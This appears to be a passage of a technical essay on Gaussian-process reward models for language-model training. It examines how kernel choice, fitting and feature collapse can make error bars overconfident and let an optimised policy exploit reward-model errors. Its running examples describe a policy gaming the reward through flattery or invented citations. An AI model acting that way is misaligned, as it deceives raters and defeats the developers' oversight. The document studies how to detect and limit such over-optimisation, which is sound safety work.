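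The worked example changes a great deal if a network extends the trend in a straight line, so that the predicted reward is $1+h/\ell$. With the exponential kernel, the lower confidence bound drops from 1 to 0.62 at $0.24\,\ell$, then climbs back past 1 at $0.92\,\ell$ and rises without limit. With $\nu=3/2$, it reaches 1.03 at $0.1\,\ell$, dips to just under 1, and exceeds its earlier peak from $0.66\,\ell$ onwards. With $\nu=5/2$, it never dips, because the error bar grows by at most about 0.91 per length-scale while the predicted reward grows by 1.

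Reinforcement learning in small steps may therefore remain near the edge under the exponential kernel, since every small step forward lowers its objective. Best-of-n sampling compares the responses it has drawn, so it selects one beyond $0.92\,\ell$ if there is one, despite the dip.

A straight line is a reasonable guess for many networks. Meronen and colleagues note that networks built from piecewise linear units extrapolate linearly, which makes classifiers arbitrarily confident far from their data. But most language models normalise their final feature vector, so a reward that is a weighted sum of its components has a ceiling, though that ceiling need not be related to $\kappa\sigma_f$.

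The squared-exponential kernel causes a further problem in these hybrids. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025), an earlier version of the method, attaches a one-dimensional Gaussian process with this kernel to each unit of the first layer. Each process learns from the outputs of a deterministic activation function, so no rater noise keeps the error bars wide, and this kernel's variance collapses fastest when the data are dense and one-dimensional. For each prediction, the newer version uses only the 50 nearest summary points. Leaving data out can only widen the error bar, so this shortcut, adopted for speed, also limits the collapse.

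Other hybrids avoid the cap. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) takes the mean from a network and the variance from a Gaussian process, because the quantity the process would have to learn from is never observed. Its kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, so it is not stationary. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* is similar. Its reward is $\theta^\top z$ and its error bar is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $H$ summarises the comparisons and the prior. Along any line out from the origin, the reward and error bar both grow in proportion to distance. The optimiser therefore either rejects a direction from the start or follows it indefinitely, depending only on the ratio of reward to error bar in that direction.

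### When the KL penalty acts first

The kernel's smoothness doesn't matter if the policy never reaches the edge of the data. One could object that the KL penalty most training runs already have stops the policy before it gets there.

A simple case shows what this depends on. Suppose that the flattery of the reference policy's responses follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $w$, and that the predicted reward rises by $g$ per unit of flattery. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{gx/\tau}$, as the optimal policy does, gives another Gaussian of the same width, with its mean shifted by

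$$\Delta=\frac{g\,w^2}{\tau},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\Delta^2}{2w^2}.$$

The KL penalty stops the policy at $\Delta$, regardless of where the data end. If the preference data contain 10,000 responses from the reference policy, the most flattering is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If the policy diverges only in flattery, its average passes that point at about 7 nats. The true objective in OpenAI's experiments typically began to fall at around 10 nats, so such a policy could well be past the edge of the data by then. A policy that spread 10 nats evenly over 100 independent traits would move less than half a standard deviation in each and stay well inside the data in every one.

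How well the KL penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward model's score into the true reward and an error. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed (extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy gives a response with a very large score $t$ about $c/t$ of the time, which adds about $c$ to the average, while the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Its average true reward can stay at the reference policy's level.

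If the tails are light, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They doubt that the independence assumption holds in practice, and a reward model that overrates increasingly flattering answers violates it.

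A hybrid with a stationary kernel cannot fix this failure of the KL penalty, because subtracting at most $\kappa\sigma_f$ from a heavy-tailed score leaves it heavy-tailed. A full Gaussian process with a stationary kernel and a constant prior mean avoids the problem. Its posterior mean is bounded, because it is that constant plus a finite weighted sum of kernels, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case.

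Developers also add error bars partly so that they can weaken the KL penalty, which holds back good changes along with bad ones. Coste and colleagues found that a KL weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation with a pessimistic ensemble, while a single reward model needed 0.2. In the Gaussian case above, that reduction would let the policy move 20 times as far before the KL penalty stopped it. If the KL penalty had previously held the policy just inside the range of the data, the error bar would now have to stop it.

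## What happens when the assumed smoothness is wrong

The width of a pessimistic optimiser's error bars limits how cautious it can be, and that width depends on an assumption about smoothness that nobody can check directly against the reward. A kernel *oversmooths* if it assumes a smoother function than the true reward, and *undersmooths* if it assumes a rougher one. The two mistakes affect a warning signal very differently. Fitting the kernel's parameters to the data can reduce both, but mainly where there are data.

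### Two unequal mistakes

The next table uses the small dataset from before, with exact scores at $0$, $-\ell/2$ and $-\ell$, and a policy that has moved to $h=\ell$. The true reward is a random draw from one kernel while the model uses another, both with the same length-scale and a prior standard deviation of 1. The table compares the model's error bar with the typical (root-mean-square) error of its prediction.

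| True reward drawn from | Squared-exponential model: error bar | Actual error | Exponential model: error bar | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| $\nu=3/2$ | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| $\nu=1/2$ | 0.57 | 2.19 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The error bars don't change from row to row, because they depend only on where the data lie. The exponential model undersmooths in the first two rows, and its error bar is at most 12% too wide. Its prediction error is 0.83, where the right kernel would achieve 0.57. The squared-exponential model oversmooths in the last two rows, and in the last its error bar is almost four times too narrow. Its prediction there is worse than guessing zero everywhere, which gives an error of 1. The large weights it places on neighbouring scores turn small irregularities into large extrapolation errors.

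These are averages over random rewards, but there is only one true reward. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, define overconfidence for a single fixed function with exact data. A model is asymptotically overconfident at an input $z$ if

$$\frac{|r(z)-\mu(z)|}{s(z)}\to\infty$$

as the number of observations grows, and underconfident if the ratio tends to zero. In the first case no fixed multiple of the error bar is enough in the long run. They call a model honest if it is neither, and add that this is a weak requirement, which guarantees nothing about any particular dataset.

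The ratio's behaviour is well understood for Matérn kernels when the data fill a bounded region. Karvonen (2022), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation*, compares the two cases. If the kernel undersmooths, the reward has a finite norm, so a fixed multiple of the error bar covers it at every input and for every $n$, but the prediction may improve more slowly than the reward's smoothness would allow. If the kernel oversmooths, the prediction still converges at the best rate possible for rewards that rough, but the error bar shrinks at the faster rate set by the kernel's smoothness.

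Suppose the reward with a kink has one input dimension and is modelled with a $\nu=5/2$ kernel. Using 100 times as many exact scores reduces the largest prediction error near the kink about 100-fold, but it reduces the error bar 100,000-fold, so the error grows about 1,000-fold relative to the error bar.

Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the error bars. A team that compared kernels by prediction error over well-covered responses might see nothing wrong with the smoother one, because oversmoothing does not slow the rate at which that error falls. It does make the error bars too narrow, which is harmful because a pessimistic optimiser relies on them. Undersmoothing makes the optimiser pass up good responses, but more data can correct that later. Error bars that are too narrow hide the need to collect more data.

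### A fitted squared-exponential kernel

Since people usually fit the length-scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, one might expect rough data to correct an over-smooth kernel. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, tested this idea mathematically in the Gaussian white-noise model, an idealised form of regression in which one observes a whole function on $[0,1]$ with noise on top. In terms of the function's coefficients $f_i$ in a basis of waves, the observations are

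$$Y_i=f_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}Z_i,\qquad i=1,2,\dots,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $n$ plays the part of the sample size. The prior makes the coefficients independent Gaussians with variances $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$. This is not exactly the squared-exponential kernel but a close imitation, and the scaling parameter $a$ acts like an inverse length-scale. The uncertainty set is a ball around the posterior mean that holds a chosen share, say 95%, of the posterior probability.

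The result concerns *self-similar* functions, whose squared coefficients stay between two constant multiples of $i^{-1-2\beta}$ for some $\beta>0$. Such functions have finite smoothness that is visible at every scale. No method can give reliable uncertainty sets of optimal size for all functions of unknown smoothness, because some functions look smooth in the data but are rough at higher frequencies. Self-similarity rules those functions out, so the remaining cases ought to be easy, and other priors do give reliable sets under conditions of this kind. Hadji and Szabó prove that with the imitation squared-exponential prior and $a$ fitted by maximum marginal likelihood, the probability that the ball contains the true function tends to zero. This holds even if one widens the ball by any factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

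A rough calculation shows where the square root of the logarithm comes from. The prior variance falls below the noise variance $1/n$ at some index $I$. The posterior follows the data up to that index and sets later coefficients close to zero, so the squared radius of the ball is about $I/n$. The neglected coefficients of a self-similar function contribute a squared error of about $I^{-2\beta}$. A larger $I$ improves the fit, but under this prior each extra coefficient costs about $\log n$ in the marginal likelihood, up to a constant, because most of the admitted coefficients have a prior variance far above the noise. The fit therefore settles where

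$$n\,I^{-2\beta}\approx I\log n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{I^{-2\beta}}{I/n}\approx\log n.$$

The squared error exceeds the squared radius by a factor of about $\log n$. For a prior whose variances decrease as a power of $i$ at the right rate, the average penalty per coefficient is constant, and the $\log n$ factor does not appear.

The gap is modest: ignoring constants, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is 2.6 at $n=1{,}000$ and 3.7 at a million. Coverage still drops to zero because, for large $n$, the radius and the distance to the truth hardly vary from one dataset to the next, so a ball that is slightly too small misses the truth nearly every time. The theorem therefore undermines the stated 95%, but by itself it describes error bars that are only a few times too narrow, in a region full of data.

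The same procedure works if the function really is analytic, with coefficients that decay exponentially. For functions with $\sum_i f_i^2e^{2i\gamma}$ bounded and $\gamma\ge1/2$, widening the ball by a large enough constant factor makes coverage tend to one, and the ball's size is nearly optimal. Hadji and Szábo also prove that two repairs work for rougher functions. The first widens the ball by a multiple of $\log n$, which is enough for a class of functions somewhat larger than the self-similar ones. The second multiplies the fitted $a$ by $\log n$, which shortens the length-scale, so that self-similar functions need only a constant widening.

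Their simulations use the real squared-exponential kernel, with ordinary regression data at random inputs. The test function has a sharp peak near 0.318, where its waves line up. They drew 100 datasets of each size and counted how often a pointwise 95% interval contained the truth:

| Method | At 0.25, $n=100$ | At 0.25, $n=1{,}000$ | At the peak, $n=100$ | At the peak, $n=1{,}000$ | Average width, $n=1{,}000$ |
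|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 84% | 57% | 1% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by $\log n$ | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Scaling multiplied by $\log n$ | 98% | 97% | 35% | 50% | 0.43 |

At a third point, 0.75, the standard fit covered the truth 97% of the time with $n=1{,}000$, so the failure is local. More data made it worse at 0.25. The wide intervals succeed because they are seven times as wide. The rescaled fit, which Hadji and Szábo prefer, still misses the peak about half the time. A second experiment used binary outcomes with a logistic link, which is closer to preference comparisons. The standard intervals covered the peak in 29% of runs with 100 observations and in 12% with 500.

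A model that smooths over a sharp peak underestimates the reward there, which is harmless to a pessimistic optimiser. But a Gaussian process with a zero prior mean treats a function and its negative symmetrically, so negating the test function turns the peak into a sharp dip and leaves the coverage unchanged. The model then overestimates the reward at the dip, where the true reward is lowest.

### Fitting the prior variance

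The news for Matérn kernels is better. Karvonen and colleagues keep the kernel's shape fixed and fit only the prior variance, which has a closed form when the data are exact. If $K$ is the kernel matrix for $\sigma_f=1$ and $\mathbf t$ the vector of scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\frac{\mathbf t^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf t}{n}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{n},$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the RKHS norm of the posterior mean. If the reward needs a complicated interpolant, the norm is large and every error bar widens.

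If the reward has a finite norm, the worst-case bound limits the error to $\|r\|\,s(z)$, with $s$ computed for $\sigma_f=1$. The fitted error bar is $\hat\sigma_f\,s(z)$, so the error is at most $\|r\|/\hat\sigma_f=\sqrt n\,\|r\|/\|\mu\|$ times the error bar. The norm of the posterior mean, $\|\mu\|$, never falls as exact data accumulate, so this factor grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. Karvonen and colleagues call this "slow" overconfidence.

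They then extend the bound to rewards too rough for the kernel. The fitted $\sigma_f$ grows with $n$, which makes up for most of the mismatch. The ratio is again at most of order $\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, however large the difference in smoothness. In the kink example, 100 times as much data increased the ratio 1,000-fold when $\sigma_f$ was fixed, but the increase is about 10-fold when $\sigma_f$ is fitted. Their experiments offer limited evidence that even this bound is too pessimistic, since the error bars did not appear to shrink $\sqrt n$ times faster than the error.

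The extension assumes that the scores are exact, the inputs cover a bounded region evenly, and the length-scale stays fixed. It also assumes that the reward has one definite degree of smoothness, in much the same sense as a self-similar function, and falls to zero before the edge of the region, though Karvonen and colleagues suspect that they could drop this last requirement.

None of these guarantees applies to a policy that has left the data, where a fitted variance can do harm. Suppose that the reward rises linearly by one unit over the rated range, the length-scale equals the width of that range, and the mean score is zero. With the exponential kernel and evenly spaced exact scores, the formula gives $\hat\sigma_f\approx0.89/\sqrt n$, which is 0.089 for 100 scores and 0.0089 for 10,000. A stationary kernel's error bar never exceeds $\sigma_f$, so with 10,000 scores the model gives every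 response an error bar below 0.01, however unlike the rated responses it is, even though the rated rewards span one unit.

This happens because a straight line is far smoother than a typical sample from the exponential kernel. Each additional score is further evidence that the reward varies less over short distances than the kernel implies. With the length-scale fixed, the fit can only account for this by reducing the variance, which also shrinks the error bar far from the data. Fitting the length-scale as well does not solve the problem. The likelihood is then highest at a very long length-scale, and the error bar one range-width past the data is about 0.1 with 100 scores and 0.01 with 10,000. Noise slows the decline. In a similar calculation with noisy scores and a fixed length-scale, 100 times as many scores roughly halve the fitted $\sigma_f$. A developer who chose the roughest common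 kernel for safety could still lose much of that safety when fitting it.

### Estimating the smoothness itself

One could also estimate $\nu$ from the data. Karvonen studies the maximum-likelihood estimate from exact, evenly spread data, with the other parameters fixed. In the limit of infinite data, the estimate cannot fall below the reward's true smoothness. If the reward is self-similar and vanishes outside the data region, the estimate converges to the right value, the $\nu$ whose samples resemble the reward. For a one-dimensional reward of this kind with a kink, that value is $\nu=3/2$.

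For a safety signal, this guarantee protects more against the less harmful mistake. It rules out undersmoothing for every reward that meets the basic conditions, but rules out oversmoothing only for the self-similar ones. Karvonen describes both maximum likelihood and cross-validation as ways of finding the simplest model that explains the data, where a simpler model is one whose variance shrinks faster, so both favour the narrowest error bars consistent with the data. For cross-validation, which scores each observation against a prediction from the others, the proved lower limit is weaker by half the number of input dimensions, though Karvonen thinks the true limit is probably higher.

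The theorem also requires the true smoothness to exceed half the number of input dimensions. This requirement is mild in one dimension but, like the finite-norm condition, very demanding with 4,096 features, so we can conclude little from the theory about a kernel placed directly on such a space.

A corollary that matters more for over-optimisation is that the estimate of $\nu$ grows without limit if the reward is infinitely smooth over the region the data cover. In the flattery example, the reward curves smoothly upward over the rated range and turns down just past it. The estimate of $\nu$ therefore rises as ratings accumulate, and the low-variance zone, which extends about $\ell\sqrt{\nu/2}$ past the edge of the rated range, spreads over the region where the reward turns down.

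No estimation method can avoid this problem with the same data, because two reward functions that agree on every rated response produce the same fitted parameters, predictions and error bars, however much they differ elsewhere. Protection outside the data has to come from an assumption that the developer imposes and the fit cannot override, such as an upper limit on $\nu$ or a lower limit on $\sigma_f$.

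### Does a short length-scale rescue the squared-exponential kernel?

Defenders of the squared-exponential kernel can reasonably reply that the theorems about its vanishing variance hold the length-scale $\ell$ fixed. They can argue that real rewards are rough, that fitting the kernel to rough data will shorten $\ell$, and that with a short $\ell$ the error bar widens quickly outside the data.

Karvonen and Oates reject this because a shorter length-scale slows the decline of the variance both inside and outside the data. In their worked case, $\ell$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, at a rate chosen to make their upper bound on the variance fall like $n^{-2s}$. The bound would fall this fast for a Matérn kernel with $\nu=s$ too, but here it does so even with no data nearby. The rule for crowded observations gives the same answer, because the low-variance zone, which is about $\ell\sqrt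 n$ wide, keeps its width when $\ell$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

This settles the matter only for length-scales that shrink no faster. Suppose instead that $\ell$ falls until it is just twice the spacing between neighbouring exact scores, and that the scores fill a half-line. The prediction theory used earlier for dense data also works on a grid, and gives these error bars as fractions of the prior:

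| Spacings past the last score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bar | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Deep inside the data, the error bar midway between two scored points is below 0.0001. So with a short enough length-scale, the variance can be tiny inside the data and close to its prior value a few steps outside, which means fitting can sometimes help.

The answer therefore depends on how short a length-scale the fit selects. With exact scores from a rough function, balancing the terms of the likelihood suggests an $\ell$ larger than the spacing by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the defenders are right in that case. With noisy scores, the fit can attribute roughness to noise, so $\ell$ shrinks much more slowly as data are added, and the warning moves closer to the data slowly too. In the white-noise model of Hadji and Szábo, the fitted $a$ grows no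 faster than $n^{1/(1+2\beta)}$. A kink corresponds to $\beta=3/2$, so 100 times as much data shortens the length-scale by a factor of about 3 at most.

The reply also assumes that the roughness lies among the responses that were rated. In the flattery example it lies elsewhere, so nothing in the data lowers the fitted length-scale $\ell$. Karvonen expects, but does not prove, that if a function has a finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel with some length-scale, the fitted length-scale will not end up below that value. This kernel extrapolates most confidently when the length-scale is long and the trend is smooth.

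An isotropic kernel could give some protection by accident, because it has one length-scale for all directions. If raters react sharply to factual errors, the fit may shorten $\ell$ for flattery too, and the error bar on flattery would then widen early. Giving each input dimension its own length-scale, a common refinement, would remove this protection.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

A similar problem arises in safe Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function, using a Gaussian process to choose each new measurement. In the safe version, some inputs would crash a robot or hurt a patient, so the algorithm may only try inputs for which its lower bound on the value is above a threshold. The best-known method, SafeOpt, starts from a few inputs known to be safe and extends the safe set using the Gaussian process's lower bound, $\mu-\beta s$, and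 a limit on the function's slope. The multiplier $\beta$ has the same role as $\kappa$ in the lower confidence bound.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examine how $\beta$ is chosen. In the theory, $\beta$ is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm plus a noise term. As far as they know, every implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, often a constant 2, 3 or 4.

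To test the constant 2 in the band $\mu\pm2s$, they generated 100 functions on $[-2,2]$ with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel, and gave the model the correct kernel and length-scale. They generated 10,000 datasets for each function, each with 100 noisy observations from $[0,1]$. On average, the function left the band somewhere on $[-2,2]$ in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. Three quarters of the interval had no data, so this tested extrapolation as well as fit. Far from the data the band is $\pm2$, while a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

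They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, each time from a random safe starting point, and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe input:

| How the multiplier was set | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Theory, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Theory, with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The last two rows used a setting that permits violations in at most 1% of runs. Understating the norm by a factor of four raised the violation rate to 13%, even though the kernel was correct in every case and only the multiplier was wrong. If the kernel is too smooth, the true norm can be infinite, as it is for a function with a kink under the squared-exponential kernel, and then no finite value is correct.

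A developer also cannot measure the norm from data. The interpolant through exact data has the smallest norm of any function that fits them, so data give only a lower bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and conclude that none lets a practitioner turn realistic knowledge about a problem into an upper bound. If the developer chooses a very large value instead, the algorithm may find nothing it can classify as safe and stop exploring.

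Their remedy, an algorithm called LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It treats an input as safe if a nearby measurement stays above the threshold after subtracting a limit on the noise and a limit on the function's slope times the distance between the two points. If both limits are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe input. The Gaussian process only decides which safe input to try next, so a wrong kernel slows the search but does not make it unsafe.

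In the earlier example, where the reward's slope changes from $1/\ell$ to $-1/\ell$ at the edge of the data, a slope limit of $1/\ell$ gives a lower bound of exactly $1-h/\ell$, so the optimiser stays at the edge, as it does with the exponential kernel. Unlike a stationary error bar, this penalty keeps growing with distance, so it exceeds the gain predicted by a network that extrapolates in a straight line with a slope below the limit. But this method requires knowing the limit. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it from measurements, because the measurements needed would themselves have to be safe. A reward that jumps also has no finite slope limit.

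Safe Bayesian optimisation is in one respect easier than training a policy against a fixed reward model, because after every step the algorithm measures the true function at the new input and corrects its model. The policy can move far from the reward model's training data with no new human judgements to correct the reward model.

### What held-out data can show

All this matters more because people mostly don't know how rough human rewards are, and preference data are badly suited to finding out. Kernels differ most at very short distances, where the reward changes little under any of them. Even under the exponential kernel with $\sigma_f=1$, the rewards of two points a hundredth of a length-scale apart typically differ by only 0.14. If the noise in each rating is as large as $\sigma_f$, one comparison has a noise of 1.41, and it takes 100 comparisons of the same pair to reduce that to 0.14.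 Pooling many pairs is more efficient, but it would still take about 10,000 pairs, each rated twice, for the exponential kernel's typical squared difference to be one standard error above zero. That assumes raters give numerical differences, which carry more information than choices.

The reward is probably rough in places, since one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. But one abrupt change does not determine a value of $\nu$ for the whole reward, which may vary smoothly with tone and abruptly with factual content.

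When the smoothness is unknown, people usually check calibration instead, by holding back some of the data and seeing whether 95% intervals contain about 95% of the held-back ratings. This is worth doing, but it has little power to detect the wrong kernel. In the earlier noisy example, with 100 ratings per length-scale, the error bar at the edge of the data is 0.36 for the exponential kernel and 0.20 for the squared-exponential. A new rating adds noise of 1, so the two models predict spreads of 1.06 and 1.02. It would take a very large test to tell these apart, even though one error bar is nearly twice the other.

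Averaging coverage over the inputs also hides local failures. In the simulations above, the intervals had 97% coverage at one input but 0% at the peak. A sharp peak or dip occupies only a small share of the inputs, so poor coverage there has little effect on the average.

The held-out set contains hardly any extreme responses. If a policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, its responses are, on a geometric average, $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as they were under the reference policy. Roughly, it always writes the kind of response that the reference policy wrote once in 22,000 attempts. A test set of 5,000 comparisons between reference responses contains 10,000 responses, so on average it would include less than one of that kind. The error bars on such responses could therefore be wrong by any factor without changing the measured calibration.

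A stricter test holds out the most extreme responses instead of a random sample. Developers could fit the Gaussian process to the less flattering half of the rated responses and check whether its intervals cover the rewards of the more flattering half. If the intervals miss far more of those rewards than they should, the kernel is overconfident when extrapolating, and optimisation will require it to extrapolate. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because raters may start to penalise flattery only at levels beyond any they have seen.

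## When distances in a learned feature space mislead

The examples so far placed responses on a line according to how flattering they were. Real text has no such line. A Gaussian process over text instead compares the feature vectors that a neural network computes, so the full kernel is

$$k(z,z') = k_{\text{base}}\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the feature vector of a prompt and response and $k_{\text{base}}$ is an ordinary kernel, such as a Matérn. Researchers call this composition a deep kernel. If the base kernel is stationary, the correlation between two responses depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. But the deep kernel is not stationary in the responses themselves. Adding the same compliment to two answers can move one feature vector a long way and leave the other almost where it was.

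The error bars then depend on two assumptions about the network. The first is that responses with different true rewards have separate feature vectors. The second, needed because the kernel has only one length-scale, is that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in feature space. A network can predict held-out preferences accurately even if neither assumption holds.

### Feature collapse

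Suppose raters liked answers with real citations, and a policy learns to invent citations instead. In an extreme case of feature collapse, the network maps both kinds of answer to the same feature vector, so the distance $h$ between them is zero and their correlation is 1 under every kernel. The answer with invented citations then gets the same predicted reward and error bar as the answer raters liked, whatever the value of $\nu$.

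Complete collapse limits what the policy can gain. An answer with an invented citation can match a rated answer's score, but scoring higher requires a different feature vector. That vector may be only slightly different, though. If the predicted reward can rise by ten prior standard deviations per length-scale, a move of only $0.1\,\ell$ gains one prior standard deviation. At that distance past dense, exact data, the error bar is 0.43 of its prior value for the exponential kernel, 0.07 for $\nu=3/2$ and 0.01 for $\nu=5/2$. A lower confidence bound would need a $\kappa$ of about 2.3, 14 and 99 respectively to cancel the gain.

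Partial collapse therefore does the most harm under smooth kernels. Near the data, the error bar grows with distance $h$ like $h^\nu$. If the network shrinks a distance tenfold, the error bar becomes about 3 times smaller for the exponential kernel ($\nu=1/2$), 32 times smaller for $\nu=3/2$ and 316 times smaller for $\nu=5/2$.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows feature collapse in a small example. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. Without constraints, the network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an unrelated area landed on one of the clusters.

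They also trained two deep-kernel methods to classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether the methods were more uncertain about pictures of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 picture, so 0.5 is chance. One method, SV-DKL, scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one. The other, GPDNN, scored 0.876 and 0.958. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Classification accuracy was about 94% without the constraint and 96% with it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that unconstrained SV-DKL was no better than chance at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures.

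### How training can cause collapse

Developers can train the network and the Gaussian process together, by treating the network's weights as kernel parameters and maximising the marginal likelihood. For scores $\mathbf t$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf t) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf t^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf t-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I|+\text{constant}.$$

The first term measures fit and the second penalises complexity. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, prove that when the prior variance and the noise are also optimised, the first term equals $-n/2$ for every kernel, where $n$ is the number of data points. Kernels then differ only in the determinant in the second term, which shrinks as the data points become more correlated. A flexible network can correlate them by moving their feature vectors closer together. In a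 toy problem with 200 points and one input, Ober and colleagues found correlations close to 1 across the whole range, and a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly. An ordinary network with the same feature extractor did better.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), the inventors of deep kernel learning, dispute the explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They argue that the fitted prior variance itself depends on the kernel and the scores, which brings a data-fit term back in. They add that if the original argument were right, standard Gaussian-process fits would look almost like straight lines, because a very long length-scale in an ordinary kernel also shrinks the determinant.

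In an example with two rated responses, the fit chooses the prior variance, and the noise variance is held at 1% of it. When the correlation between the two responses rises from 0 to 0.99, the change in the determinant of the rescaled matrix alone improves the log-likelihood by 1.6 nats. If the two scores are equal, the fitted prior variance also halves, and the total gain is 2.3 nats. If the scores are 1 and $-1$, the fitted prior variance rises about 50-fold, and the log-likelihood falls by 2.3 nats overall.

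Wilson and colleagues are right that the objective does not favour merging everything, because it favours merging responses with similar scores and separating responses with different scores. This is only partly reassuring about over-optimisation. No rater has scored the exploit, so nothing in the objective keeps its feature vector away from those of the good responses.

Freezing an already trained network stops the marginal likelihood from causing collapse. But ordinary training can cause it too, because an unconstrained network can discard information it does not need for its predictions, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. If no answer in the preference data had invented citations, predicting the preferences did not require the network to distinguish invented citations from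 real ones.

### Spectral normalisation and residual connections

The usual protection against collapse relies on residual blocks, which most modern networks, including transformers, already contain. A residual block adds a correction $g(u)$ to its input $u$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,|u-u'| \;\le\; |u+g(u)-u'-g(u')| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,|u-u'|.$$

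After $B$ blocks, the factors become $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, two different inputs cannot map to the same point.

Spectral normalisation keeps $\alpha$ small. At each training step, an algorithm called power iteration estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$, spectral normalisation scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals $c$.

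The guarantee is weak for a deep network. With 12 blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, the lower factor is 0.0002 and the upper is 130. Two pairs of inputs that start equally far apart can therefore end up with distances that differ by a factor of more than 500,000. The guarantee also requires the input and the feature vector to have the same number of dimensions. A reward model breaks this condition when it turns hundreds of words into one vector. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) calls strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable", because an overly tight limit pushes the network towards copying its input.

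In practice, the limit is often too loose for the theorem to apply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set $c=3$, the lowest value that did not noticeably hurt accuracy, but the lower factor already reaches zero at $\alpha=1$. They say that their uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this combination, for a deep kernel that predicts thousands of quantities at once, and cites the upper bound $(1+c)^L$ for $L$ layers. This bound limits how much a network can exaggerate small differences, but it does not prevent collapse.

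For some rewards, the upper bound may even hurt. Changing one digit in a calculation barely changes the input, so a smooth network must place the right and wrong calculations close together, although raters would score them very differently. Its error bars therefore don't reflect the mistake, even though the network preserves distances between inputs.

### The SNGP method

The best-known method of this kind is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. They motivate it with a worst-case argument about classification. If an adversary may choose the true labels outside the training domain, the safest prediction there is equal probability for every class. To make that prediction in the right places, a classifier needs to know how far an input is from its training data. SNGP works as follows:

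1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation, but replace its output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The process uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1, and the network learns features to suit it.
2. Compute the approximation from $D=1{,}024$ random features, $\psi_j=\sqrt{2\sigma_f^2/D}\,\cos(w_j^{\top}\phi+b_j)$. The entries of $w_j$ are random Gaussian numbers, $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed. The output is $\beta^{\top}\psi$, and training adjusts $\beta$ together with the network.
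3. During the last pass through the data, add up the matrix $A=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\psi_i\psi_i^{\top}$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$ and $\tau$ is now a constant from the prior on $\beta$.
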